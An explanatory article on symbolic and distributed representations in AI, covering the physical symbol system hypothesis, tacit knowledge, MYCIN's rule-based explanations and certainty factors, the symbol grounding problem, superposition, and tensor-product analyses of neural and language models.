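# Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Representation in AI, and Why People Prefer Symbolic Explanations

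## Symbols, vectors and explanations: the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) has two main ways of representing information such as the sentence "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system stores it as a structure of words and applies explicit rules to that structure. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, stores it as a list of numbers. Almost nobody can read these numbers, which is a problem when someone asks the system why it made a decision. People usually give their own reasons in words and expect machines to do the same. Researchers have therefore studied why explanations take this form and how to get them from systems that do not work in words internally.

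Linguists write the sentence as a syntax tree, a diagram that divides it into parts and labels them:

```
sentence
├── subject: cats
└── predicate
    ├── verb: chase
    └── object: dogs
```

Anyone who knows English and a little grammar can answer questions from the tree, such as who is chasing whom. The cats are chasing the dogs, and swapping the two nouns would reverse this. The words are *symbols*, discrete units that stand for something and combine with others by rule. A *symbolic system* reasons by applying explicit rules to structures built from symbols. For example, it might use the rule "if X chases Y, then X is behind Y", which would apply whatever X and Y are.

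For the list of numbers a toy version helps. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with words that have only two numbers each, and give "dogs" the pair [2.0, −0.3]. Let "cats" be [1.5, 0.8] and "chase" be [−0.4, 1.2] (these two pairs are made up for the purpose). Adding the three pairs gives a list for the whole sentence:

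[3.1, 1.7]

Mathematicians call such a list a vector. All three words contributed to both 3.1 and 1.7, so neither number stands for any single word. A *distributed* or *sub-symbolic* representation like this one holds information as a pattern over many numbers, each of which helps represent many things. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers. They also need more than addition, because "dogs chase cats" would give the same sum as "cats chase dogs". The sum loses the *binding*, the record of which word fills which position.

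A reader learns nothing from [3.1, 1.7] alone, but comparing it with other lists makes it more useful. If a network's list for "kittens" is close to its list for "cats", the network probably treats the two words alike. The tree doesn't show this similarity, because "cats" and "kittens" are just different words in it.

A *concept* is a category or property that people can name and recognise, such as "cat", "animal" or "striped". A symbolic system typically has a symbol for each concept it uses. In a distributed representation, a concept is at best a pattern in the numbers that someone has to find. *Grounding* is the link between a symbol and the perceptions or internal states it refers to. A reader of the tree supplies this link from experience.

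### Where the contrast comes from

Newell and Simon gave the best-known statement of the symbolic view in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

A physical symbol system is a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. When an expression designates a process, the system can *interpret* the expression by carrying out the process. Any symbol can be used to designate any expression. Newell and Simon remarked that systems defined this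 way strongly resemble all general-purpose computers.

They used "necessary" to mean that any system showing general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that someone could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" meant action of the same scope as human action, suited to the system's ends and adaptive to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They regarded the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gives doctors a particular kind of cause to look for, though they may not always find it.

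Under Newell and Simon's hypothesis, a symbol system is "necessary" for general intelligence, so if a neural network shows general intelligence, analysis must find a symbol system in it. Observing that the network consists of vectors does not refute the hypothesis without that analysis.

Smolensky (1988) gave the rival account in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. Connectionism was the usual name at the time for modelling the mind with neural networks. These networks consist of simple units, each with a number called its activation. A unit computes its activation from those of its neighbours, after multiplying each by the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. The system's knowledge lies in the weights. Smolensky argued that a concept is a complex pattern of activation over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns rather than standing for something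 like a word. He called the activations of single units "subsymbols", because they are constituents of what a symbolic model would treat as one symbol. They belong to a "subconceptual" level, beneath the "conceptual" level of the ideas people consciously use.

One of his examples was a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that converted English verbs to the past tense. A speaker describes the task with words such as "go" and "went". The network represented "go" as a large pattern over very many fine-grained sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A phonetician can describe such a feature in words, but hardly anybody thinks of it when forming a past tense.

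Smolensky and the symbolic camp disagreed about the level at which intuitive thinking can be described completely, formally and precisely. He put it at the subconceptual level, and held that descriptions in ordinary concepts are possible but incomplete, informal or approximate. He argued that the disagreement remains even though an ordinary computer can run a neural network and a network can imitate a computer, because the symbols in the simulating program refer to activations and connection strengths rather than to cats or dogs. If he was right, an explanation of such a system in everyday terms will generally leave something out, however carefully someone writes it.

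Smolensky presented this as a hypothesis and declined to argue for its scientific merit. He thought it "far from clear" that networks had the power for high-level cognitive tasks. That doubt now looks wrong. McCoy and colleagues note that networks now excel at language, mathematics and computer code. But they also suspect that the vectors contain symbolic structure, so the networks' success doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

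### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Smolensky intended his account for skill and intuition. He thought a novice who consciously follows taught rules could be modelled as something like a computer executing a program, but that experts, fluent speakers and perceivers needed a different treatment. This distinction largely overlaps with an older one between *explicit knowledge*, which a person can state, such as the rules of chess, and *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but cannot fully state.

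Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the second idea famous, and recognising a face was one of his standard examples. People recognise an acquaintance at a glance, but Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that the description they give when asked how would usually fit millions of others. He described how the British police of the time tried to get round this with a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, made up of different sets of eyes, lips and chins. A witness chose the ones closest to the face he remembered, but the resulting composite picture could serve only as one clue among others. Even a genuine photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about.

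Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. When people recognise a face, they attend to the whole and rely on their awareness of the eyes, the mouth and how these fit together, without attending to them separately. They can say what they are attending to, but are unsure or ignorant of what they only rely on. Tacit knowledge need not be unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling his body but could not state the principles by which he keeps his balance.

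On Polanyi's account, whether knowledge is tacit depends on what a given person can state at a given time, so tacit knowledge can later become statable. A cyclist who can ride but cannot say how has tacit knowledge, even if researchers could later film the cyclist, analyse the movements and write them down. Polanyi accepted that such motion studies can identify some of the elementary movements, but he added that learning these one by one does not give a learner the knack of coordinating them.

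In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati observed that AI began with tasks for which people have explicit knowledge and moved on to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge. Machines played chess long before they were at all competent at perception. The change came once labelled pictures, speech recordings and texts were plentiful enough for programs to learn patterns that nobody could state explicitly.

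### Explaining in symbols and explaining by pointing

A *symbolic explanation* uses a vocabulary that the explainer and listener share, as in "I took it for a cat because of the pointed ears and the whiskers." A *pointing explanation* indicates the part of the image, scene or recording that the judgement is based on, as when a radiologist puts a finger on a shadow in an X-ray. A person can point to something, such as a face, even when they cannot describe it.

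The usual way to show which parts of a photograph mattered to a classifier's decision is a *saliency map*, which marks the important pixels. One simple way to make one is to cover a small patch of the photograph, run the classifier again, note how far its score for "cat" falls, and repeat this for every patch. Patches that lower the score a lot when covered get a bright colour. The map might be bright around the ears, but it doesn't show whether their shape, their fur or their contrast with the wall behind mattered.

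Polanyi had noticed the same gap in ordinary teaching. Definitions of words for external things ultimately rest on pointing at instances, and the learner has to work out for himself what the instances have in common. So a symbolic explanation depends on earlier pointing, or something like it, to ground its words.

"Shared" is the important word in the definition of a symbolic explanation, because words that explain something to one listener may not explain it to another. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) give the example of a physician who explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and another, perhaps more technical, way to her colleagues.

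*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the symbols a system uses to communicate with people from any symbols it uses in its own reasoning. A system could compute entirely with vectors and still have an interface that gives reasons in words. It could also develop symbols of its own, for efficiency, that mean nothing to anyone else. The researchers argue for including a symbolic interface, partly because they think pointing alone overloads the listener in complicated tasks, but they would also keep pointing. In EXPAND, one of the systems they describe, a person trains a program by naming the objects that matter, and an object detector converts each name into the matching region of the image, so naming an object also points to it.

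### Faithful and plausible

An explanation in either form can be convincing and wrong. Suppose a bank's learned model turns down a loan applicant, and the bank writes to her that her income is too low for the amount she wants. She believes it, but her postcode is what actually lowered her score. The bank's explanation is *plausible*, because the listener finds it convincing, but it is not *faithful*, because it doesn't report what actually produced the decision.

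The bank could discover this by changing one entry at a time. If the model still refuses her when the bank raises her income, but approves her when the bank restores the income and changes the postcode, the letter was wrong. Conversely, if a model had learned to mark down people who fill in the form in capital letters, a letter giving that as the reason would be faithful, but many recipients would assume it was a mistake.

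If the applicant trusts the unfaithful letter, she may spend a year raising her income and then be refused again, and until then she has no reason to challenge the use of her postcode. Sreedharan and colleagues mention loan decisions because they read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to explanations they can contest. The simplest explanation they suggest is a trace of the reasoning steps that led to the decision. This trace would be faithful, but a customer who could not follow the steps might not find it convincing or even informative.

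The same test applies to saliency maps. A map that highlights a cat's face looks right to almost any viewer, even if the classifier was relying on the sofa.

### Three contrasts that people run together

Discussions of this subject often confuse three contrasts. The first, between symbolic and distributed, concerns how a system stores information. The second, between verbal and perceptual, concerns whether the material is words or sights and sounds. The third, between rule-based and similarity-based, concerns whether the system reaches a decision by applying a stated condition or by comparing the new case with familiar ones. These contrasts are separate, so symbols do not always go with words and rules, or vectors with images and resemblance.

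Smolensky noted that cognitive science had taken language as its model from the start, so the symbols in its theories meant much the same as English words. He also noted that vectors, unlike symbols, can be nearer to or farther from one another, and that a network's generalisations depend largely on those distances. The distances measure similarity with almost no extra machinery, whereas a symbolic system has to represent similarity some other way.

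However, these contrasts don't always line up. A language model's inputs and outputs are verbal, but its internal representations are distributed. A musical score uses symbols to record sounds. A field guide that identifies a flower from "five petals" and "hairy stem" applies rules to visible features. A lending program might describe past customers with symbols such as "employed" and "homeowner", then use similarity to treat each new applicant like the past customer with the most matching symbols. Networks that use vectors can also behave as if they follow a rule. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a small network to reverse lists of letters, such as turning Q M Z into Z M Q. All ten scored 100% on lists that weren't in their training data, so their behaviour fits the rule exactly, even though each network stores all its information about a list in a vector.

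Tacit knowledge also does not fall wholly on the symbolic or the sub-symbolic side. Native speakers constantly use grammar that they mostly cannot state, so a verbal skill can still be tacit. Experiments on explanation need similar care. If people in a study prefer a written reason to a marked-up photograph, the result is evidence about words and pictures, not about whether the system being explained reasons with symbols or decides by rule.

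## How a rule-based system reasons and explains its conclusions

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It could also explain its conclusions, and its builders wrote at length about the explanations' shortcomings.

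### Facts, rules and backward chaining

MYCIN stores a fact as an object, an attribute, a value and a number for how certain the value is. For example, the gram stain (a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups) of ORGANISM-1 is gram-negative, with full certainty. The medical knowledge is in if-then rules, about 500 of them in the later versions. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print Rule 009 in the form the program uses:

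```
PREMISE: ($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
               (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))
ACTION:  (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

In English, if an organism is gram-negative and a coccus (a round bacterium), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" of strength 0.8 that it is Neisseria. CNTXT stands for the organism the program is considering.

MYCIN works backwards from a question. To identify an organism, it collects the rules whose conclusions concern identity and tries them in turn. When a rule needs a missing fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal, and MYCIN looks for rules that could supply it. If there are none, it asks the doctor. This procedure is called backward chaining. Part of one consultation looked like this:

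```
goal: identity of ORGANISM-1
├── Rule 009: fails
└── Rule 003: needs the category
    └── goal: category of ORGANISM-1
        └── Rule 037: needs the origin of the infection
            └── goal: was the infection acquired in hospital?
                └── no rules, so ask the doctor (question 15)
```

Rule 009 fails because this organism is a rod, not a coccus. Rule 003 requires the organism's category, a broader group of bacteria, which Rule 037 can provide. If a gram-negative rod can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives evidence of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN has already established all of these conditions except the last.

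### Adding up uncertain evidence

The number attached to a conclusion is its *certainty factor*, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The factor written in a rule assumes that the rule's conditions are certain. If they are not, MYCIN multiplies the factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. If a doctor were 0.7 sure that the organism was a coccus, Rule 009 would give Neisseria a certainty of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. MYCIN ignores conditions with a certainty of 0.2 or less, partly to avoid asking the doctor pointless questions.

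When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors with this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the second piece of evidence closes half of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. Starting with 0.5 gives the same answer. In the consultation above, the doctor had entered E. coli as a possibility at 0.3, and three rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The formula implies that the rules contributed factors of about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42.

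The total rises quickly even when every rule is weak. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each give a total of 0.97. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's builders, lists this as a limitation of the method but adds that it never became a serious problem for infectious diseases. The formula is most misleading when pieces of evidence overlap. According to *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, it requires evidence to be conditionally independent, meaning that once one knows whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece of evidence should not change how likely another is. Two laboratory results that both reflect the same low white-cell count would break this condition, and MYCIN would in effect count the same evidence twice.

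Evidence against a conclusion caused a different problem. MYCIN originally combined the evidence on each side, then subtracted the opposing total from the supporting one. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold. Around 1977 the builders began dividing the difference by one minus the smaller of the two strengths, which in this example gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99.

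### Reading the explanation off the rules

When question 15 appears, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then prints its goal, to determine the organism's category, and lists the three conditions of Rule 037 that it has already established and the one it still needs. Typing WHY again shows the next goal up, to determine the organism's identity, and Rule 003. The HOW command moves down to the rules behind a conclusion. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it prints that Rule 027 gave this a certainty of 0.8.

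MYCIN can produce these answers because it keeps a *history tree*, a record much like the diagram above, with every goal, every rule it tried and the reason for each failure. Programmers wrote all the rules with 60 basic functions and gave each function a template, an English phrase with blanks to fill in. MYCIN uses these templates to print rules in English, so a new rule made from the same functions needs no separate description.

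The history tree also covers conclusions that MYCIN did not reach. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN printed that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that this rule requires the organism to be a coccus.

These explanations are faithful to MYCIN's inference because they come from the rules it applied and its record of applying them. If a bank used such a system to score loan applicants lower because of their postcode, the postcode rule would appear in the trace. The explanation feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule as program code. The team realised that doctors could use it too if it printed English, and Randall Davis later turned it into WHY and added HOW.

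MYCIN's explanations of which rules it tries and when are less certain to be accurate than its other explanations. Programmers wrote their own understanding of the code that makes these choices into the explanation routines, as Scott and colleagues describe, and MYCIN doesn't inspect the code itself. If someone changed the code without updating the routines, MYCIN could describe its own procedure incorrectly.

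### The medical reasons missing from the rules

MYCIN treats every WHY as a question about which rule needs the information it requested and which goal that rule serves. It therefore cannot answer a doctor who wants to know why the rule is medically sound.

When William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, in a program called GUIDON, he discovered how much the rules left out. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. MYCIN could report that it had applied the rule to a six-year-old, but it could not explain that the rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule had puzzled Clancey when he was new to the project, and he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*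 (1993) that he wrote an essay in April 1975 asking why it was so difficult to understand.

A doctor also needs to know the reason for the rule to judge whether breaking it would be reasonable. If the infection might kill the child, a doctor who knows that the rule is meant to protect the child's teeth may decide to prescribe tetracycline anyway.

Other rules include conditions without showing what they are for. Under Rule 535, if a meningitis patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. The rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, and they included the age condition so that MYCIN would not ask about drinking when the patient was a child. MYCIN prints both conditions in the same way, so the age condition looks like medical evidence. MYCIN also considers alcoholism before steroid treatment, which comes up in Rule 543, because it tries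 these rules in the order in which people entered them. A student might look for a diagnostic strategy behind this order.

The certainty factors are also unclear. The rule for burned patients emphasises the bacterium Pseudomonas partly because such infections are often fatal and resist common antibiotics. The reader therefore sees a single number that combines how likely the infection is with how bad it would be to miss it.

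Clancey's remedy was to connect rules to a general account of how infections develop. He describes a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. For the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. This is more informative than the rule alone, but MYCIN did not work through these steps when it applied the rule. The added text justifies the rule, and the history tree cannot be used to check whether that justification is correct.

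A justification can be useful even when it is false. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but Clancey thought it still worked as a memory aid. Clancey (1993) later described rule justifications in general as design rationales given after the fact. They help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

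It is also not obvious how much detail to add. One could explain how tetracycline binds in bone, then which molecules are involved, and eventually the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey answered that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the listener already understands. Most people do not need to hear why black teeth are undesirable. The right stopping point therefore depends on the listener, but as Wallis and Shortliffe pointed out, MYCIN did not adapt its explanations to the person asking.

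### Traces too long to read

A complete trace can be hard to use because it is so long. In one example, a doctor asks how MYCIN used ORGANISM-1's oxygen requirements, and the answer lists 17 rules. Three used the information, five failed because of it, and nine would have used it but failed for some other reason. The rules that Scott and colleagues print average about four conditions each, so printing all 17 in full would give the doctor nearly 70 conditions to read.

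MYCIN printed only the rule numbers and let the doctor ask about individual failures. This saved space, but a doctor who hadn't memorised the rules couldn't tell from the numbers which failures to ask about. The list also didn't rank the rules by how much they affected the diagnosis.

Much of a trace's length comes from the way MYCIN searches. To check whether an infection is meningitis, it tries every rule about the type of infection, including those for other types, so a full record contains many dead ends. Leaving them out shortens the trace, but sometimes the doctor wants to know about them, as in the streptococcus question. Researchers have since tested ways to shorten such traces.

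Other symbolic systems can have the same problem as MYCIN. In *Intersymbolic AI*, Platzer (2024) describes the building blocks of symbolic AI as interpretable in principle, "although not necessarily at the full required scale". Someone who understands each rule in a system may still be unable to follow several hundred of them at once.

### Getting the rules out of experts

Someone has to state a rule before it can appear in a trace. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls the work of getting an expert's knowledge into a program *knowledge engineering*. The work was slow and depended on what the experts could put into words. Builders of expert systems came to call this problem the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*.

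Tacit knowledge would explain the bottleneck, because interviews produce only the rules that specialists can state. MYCIN's builders extracted individual rules but never an overall scheme for organising them. The experts also tended to use phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", which the team had to convert into numbers.

Clancey reports that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. When they did give reasons, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that he doubted the reasons were steps they consciously followed. This is good evidence that experts lack ready justifications for their rules, but weaker evidence that they were using further rules they could not state, because an interviewer hears only what the expert says.

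Unusual cases made the task harder still. Clancey mentions a kind of meningitis caused by Coccidioides, an organism that people in California normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. One year, people in the San Francisco Bay Area caught it without visiting the valley, because freak winds had carried the organism over. A doctor who knows how the disease spreads can work out how they were infected, but MYCIN would have needed a rule that nobody had thought to write.

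Outside medicine, the number of exceptions grows quickly. Platzer gives the example of Tweety, who is a bird and therefore flies. If Tweety is a penguin, that conclusion is wrong, but a penguin with a jet pack can fly after all. He considers it nearly infeasible to formalise all the knowledge that common sense requires.

### What the symbols refer to

Even a complete set of rules would not explain how its symbols get their meaning. If a programmer replaced NEISSERIA with X17 and GRAMNEG with X42 everywhere in MYCIN, the program would draw the same inferences with the same certainty factors, because it only checks whether symbols match.

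Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, named this difficulty in his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. The rules of a symbolic system process symbols only by their shapes, which are arbitrary. People can interpret the symbols as referring to bacteria, but Harnad called such meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to a merry-go-round on which symbols lead only to other symbols. Someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language has the same problem, since every definition consists of more unknown words.

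Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to non-symbolic abilities, such as recognising things and acting on them. Definitions can then give the other symbols their meaning. For example, a person who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from a description.

MYCIN did useful work without any such abilities because people did the recognising. A laboratory technician looked at the bacteria, and a doctor typed in the result. This works as long as the doctor uses words the same way as the experts who wrote the rules, which is not guaranteed even in medicine. For example, MYCIN sometimes prompts the doctor to say whether the dose of an earlier drug was "adequate". A doctor with a lower standard than the rule's author could answer yes where the author would have said no, and every later step would follow correctly from the wrong answer. The builders let rule authors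 add a clarification, which appeared when a doctor typed a question mark, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that this could not remove all ambiguity.

Platzer makes a similar separation with a simpler example. If rain makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. That inference is valid whatever "rain" and "wet" refer to. Deciding from a photograph that the road is dry is a different task, which he would give to a neural network. Some systems combine the two by using a network to supply the facts that the rules apply to.

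A trace also shows little about how people chose its symbols. Doctors call a low white-cell count leukopenia, but MYCIN has no symbol for it, and the relevant rule just checks whether the count is below 2.5. In other cases a symbol's meaning drifted. Although "significance" looks the same in every rule, different rule writers used it for somewhat different things, until it covered both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample.

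So a doctor can check each step MYCIN takes from "gram-negative" and "coccus" to Neisseria, but not whether "gram-negative" was the right description of the bacteria under the microscope. When the doctor in the consultation above typed HOW to ask how MYCIN had established the gram stain, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

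## How neural networks store information, and whether symbols emerge in it

MYCIN stores the fact that ORGANISM-1 is gram-negative in one place under one name, and a programmer could delete it without changing anything else. Engineers could build a neural network the same way, with one unit per concept, so that the "dog" unit is on only when the picture contains a dog. Such a network would be easy to read, but four units could represent only four concepts, and a network that lost its "dog" unit could no longer represent dogs.

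In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over all the units. Four units that are each on or off can form 16 patterns, and twenty units can form more than a million. Related concepts can have overlapping patterns, so whatever the network learns about dogs carries over in part to wolves. A broken unit blurs many concepts slightly instead of erasing one. But a person who looks at a single unit learns very little, because each unit takes part in so many patterns.

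### Concepts as directions

A sentence brings up several concepts at once, and their patterns have to share the same units. The simplest way to combine them is addition. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with "dogs jump". If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the vector for the sentence is

[2.0 + 0.6, −0.3 + 1.8] = [2.6, 1.5]

Anyone who knows the two word vectors can work backwards from [2.6, 1.5], because the only combination that produces it is one "dogs" plus one "jump".

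The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks store each concept as a direction in the space of possible vectors, and that these concept vectors can be added together. Moving a representation along a concept's direction gives it more of that concept. There is decent evidence for this. In 2013 researchers took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and got roughly the vector for "queen", although later work questioned such results. Others have trained *linear probes*, which use a weighted sum of a network's numbers to detect whether some property is present. In 2024 a team found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

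### More concepts than numbers

Two numbers are enough to distinguish two words, but adding a third word can make a vector ambiguous. In the earlier toy example, "cats" was [1.5, 0.8]. Adding 1.70 times that vector to 0.08 times "jump" gives [2.6, 1.5], which is also the vector for "dogs jump", so the same vector could represent either "dogs jump" or a large amount of "cats" with very little "jump". The ambiguity disappears if every word is either fully present or absent, because no other selection from the three words has the same sum.

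*Superposition* means storing more concepts than each vector has numbers. To check for a concept, one can compute the scalar product of the representation and the concept's vector by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. If two concept vectors are perpendicular, their scalar product is zero and neither affects the reading of the other. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

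GPT-OSS-20b, a language model that OpenAI has made available to download, uses vectors of 2,880 numbers. Two random directions of length 1 in that space typically have a scalar product of about 0.02 in magnitude, compared with 1 for a direction and itself. A few dozen concepts present at once would therefore barely interfere with one another, but a few thousand would interfere enough to obscure one another. Superposition works best when each input involves only a small share of the concepts the network can represent.

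Storing more concepts than the network has units also makes the network harder to interpret, because concepts have to share units. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, are an attempt to separate these concepts.

### Who chases whom

A worse problem with addition is that it loses the binding, however long the vectors are. In the toy example, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to [3.1, 1.7]. A network that only added vectors would also give 4 − 7 the same vector as 7 − 4, and "if P then Q" the same vector as "if Q then P".

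The network could give the two sentences different sums by using separate, unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But it would need a vector for every word in every position, and nothing it learned about cats as subjects would help it with cats as objects.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this kind of difficulty into a general argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", a property called *systematicity*. A symbolic system has it automatically, because it uses the same symbols and rules for both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the usual networks lacked systematicity and so were not viable models of the mind. In their view, a network could be systematic only by implementing a symbol system, in which case the theory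 of the mind would still be symbolic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews this argument.

Some critics replied that specially designed networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, and others replied that people are less systematic than they claimed. The worry about systematicity turned out to be justified for many standard networks. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks learned to convert English sentences into representations of their meaning. When the training data included the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, the network often made mistakes with "hedgehog" as the object.

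### Binding words to positions by multiplication

Smolensky's answer was the *tensor product representation*. He had presented it at a conference in 1987, the year before Fodor and Pylyshyn's article, and published the full version in 1990. It describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, each paired with a *role*. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object.

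Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, one takes their tensor product, written f ⊗ r, which multiplies every number in f by every number in r and arranges the results in a grid. Adding up the grids for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole structure. McCoy and colleagues use a version with one more step:

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

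W is a table of numbers that stretches and rotates the sum into a vector with the right number of entries, and b is a fixed vector added to the result.

Pairs of letters make a small enough example to work through by hand. Let the fillers be A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles be "first" = [1, 0] and "second" = [0, 1]. Without W and b, the pair CA is

3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

and AC is [1, 3]. A reader could learn this code in a minute. Now let W replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference, and let b be [10, 5]. CA becomes [4, 2] and then [14, 7], while AC becomes [4, −2] and then [14, 3]. Neither number in [14, 7] stands for a letter any more.

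Anyone who knows W and b can still easily recover, or *unbind*, the letters. Subtracting b from [14, 7] gives [4, 2]. Half the sum of these numbers is 3, so the first letter is C, and half their difference is 1, so the second is A. The recovery is exact if W loses no information and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a combination of the others. If "first" and "second" had the same vector, CA and AC would again be identical.

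The vector for "cats" is the same in every role, so a network that represents "cats chase dogs" in this way already has the parts for "dogs chase cats". Smolensky's construction shows that a network can be systematic even though no single unit stands for a word. It doesn't show that training produces such networks. In 1990 Smolensky thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for networks to learn linguistic representations at all.

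### Replacing part of a network with an equation

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, have now looked for tensor products in networks that nobody designed to have them. They call their method DISCOVER, and explain it with the list-reversing networks described earlier. The first half of such a network, the encoder, turns a list such as Q M Z into one vector, and the second half, the decoder, turns that vector into Z M Q. DISCOVER replaces the encoder in three steps:

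1. The researchers choose the fillers, here the letters, and guess what the roles might be.
2. They train the equation by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until its output is as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
3. They feed the equation's vectors to the original decoder and count how often it produces the complete correct answer.

This count is close to *fidelity*, the share of cases in which a simpler stand-in gives the same output as the model it explains. But DISCOVER's count includes only correct answers, so it leaves out cases where the stand-in reproduces the network's mistakes. This hardly matters for the reversing networks, because they make no mistakes on the test lists.

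The decoder's accuracy depends heavily on the guess about roles. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the decoder was right on at least 99.98% of the test lists for all ten networks. Counting only from the right did nearly as well. Counting only from the left did badly, which makes sense because the network has to start its answer with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role also did badly, but it worked reasonably well for other networks that the researchers trained to put letters into alphabetical order, a task in which the original order does not matter.

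So the equation doesn't fit just anything, and extra roles didn't guarantee a better fit. A scheme that identified each position by its neighbouring letters had 729 roles but did worse than the two-ended scheme, which had 21. The two-ended scheme also worked for copying and for interleaving letters from the two ends of a list. Across the three tasks and four network designs, its average accuracy was never below 97.3%.

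### Seven language models

Language models are harder to analyse because each layer produces a separate vector for every word or punctuation mark. The researchers needed models with public weights that fitted on a single graphics processor, which ruled out the largest systems. They tested Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

They began with the vector for the full stop, since a model could use it to collect information about the whole sentence. They trained an extra network to reconstruct sentences from this vector. It reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", perfectly, and typically reconstructed more than half of the complicated ones word for word. With the equation's vectors, it did equally well on the simple sentences and better on the complicated ones. However, this experiment cannot show whether the language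 models themselves use the information, because the extra network reconstructed the sentences.

The researchers dealt with that problem in GPT-OSS by replacing its vectors for the changing part of the prompt with the equation's vectors at all 25 layers, then letting the model itself produce the answer. They tested it on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. With its own vectors, GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives and over 96% on each of the other tasks. With the equation's vectors, the largest difference in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

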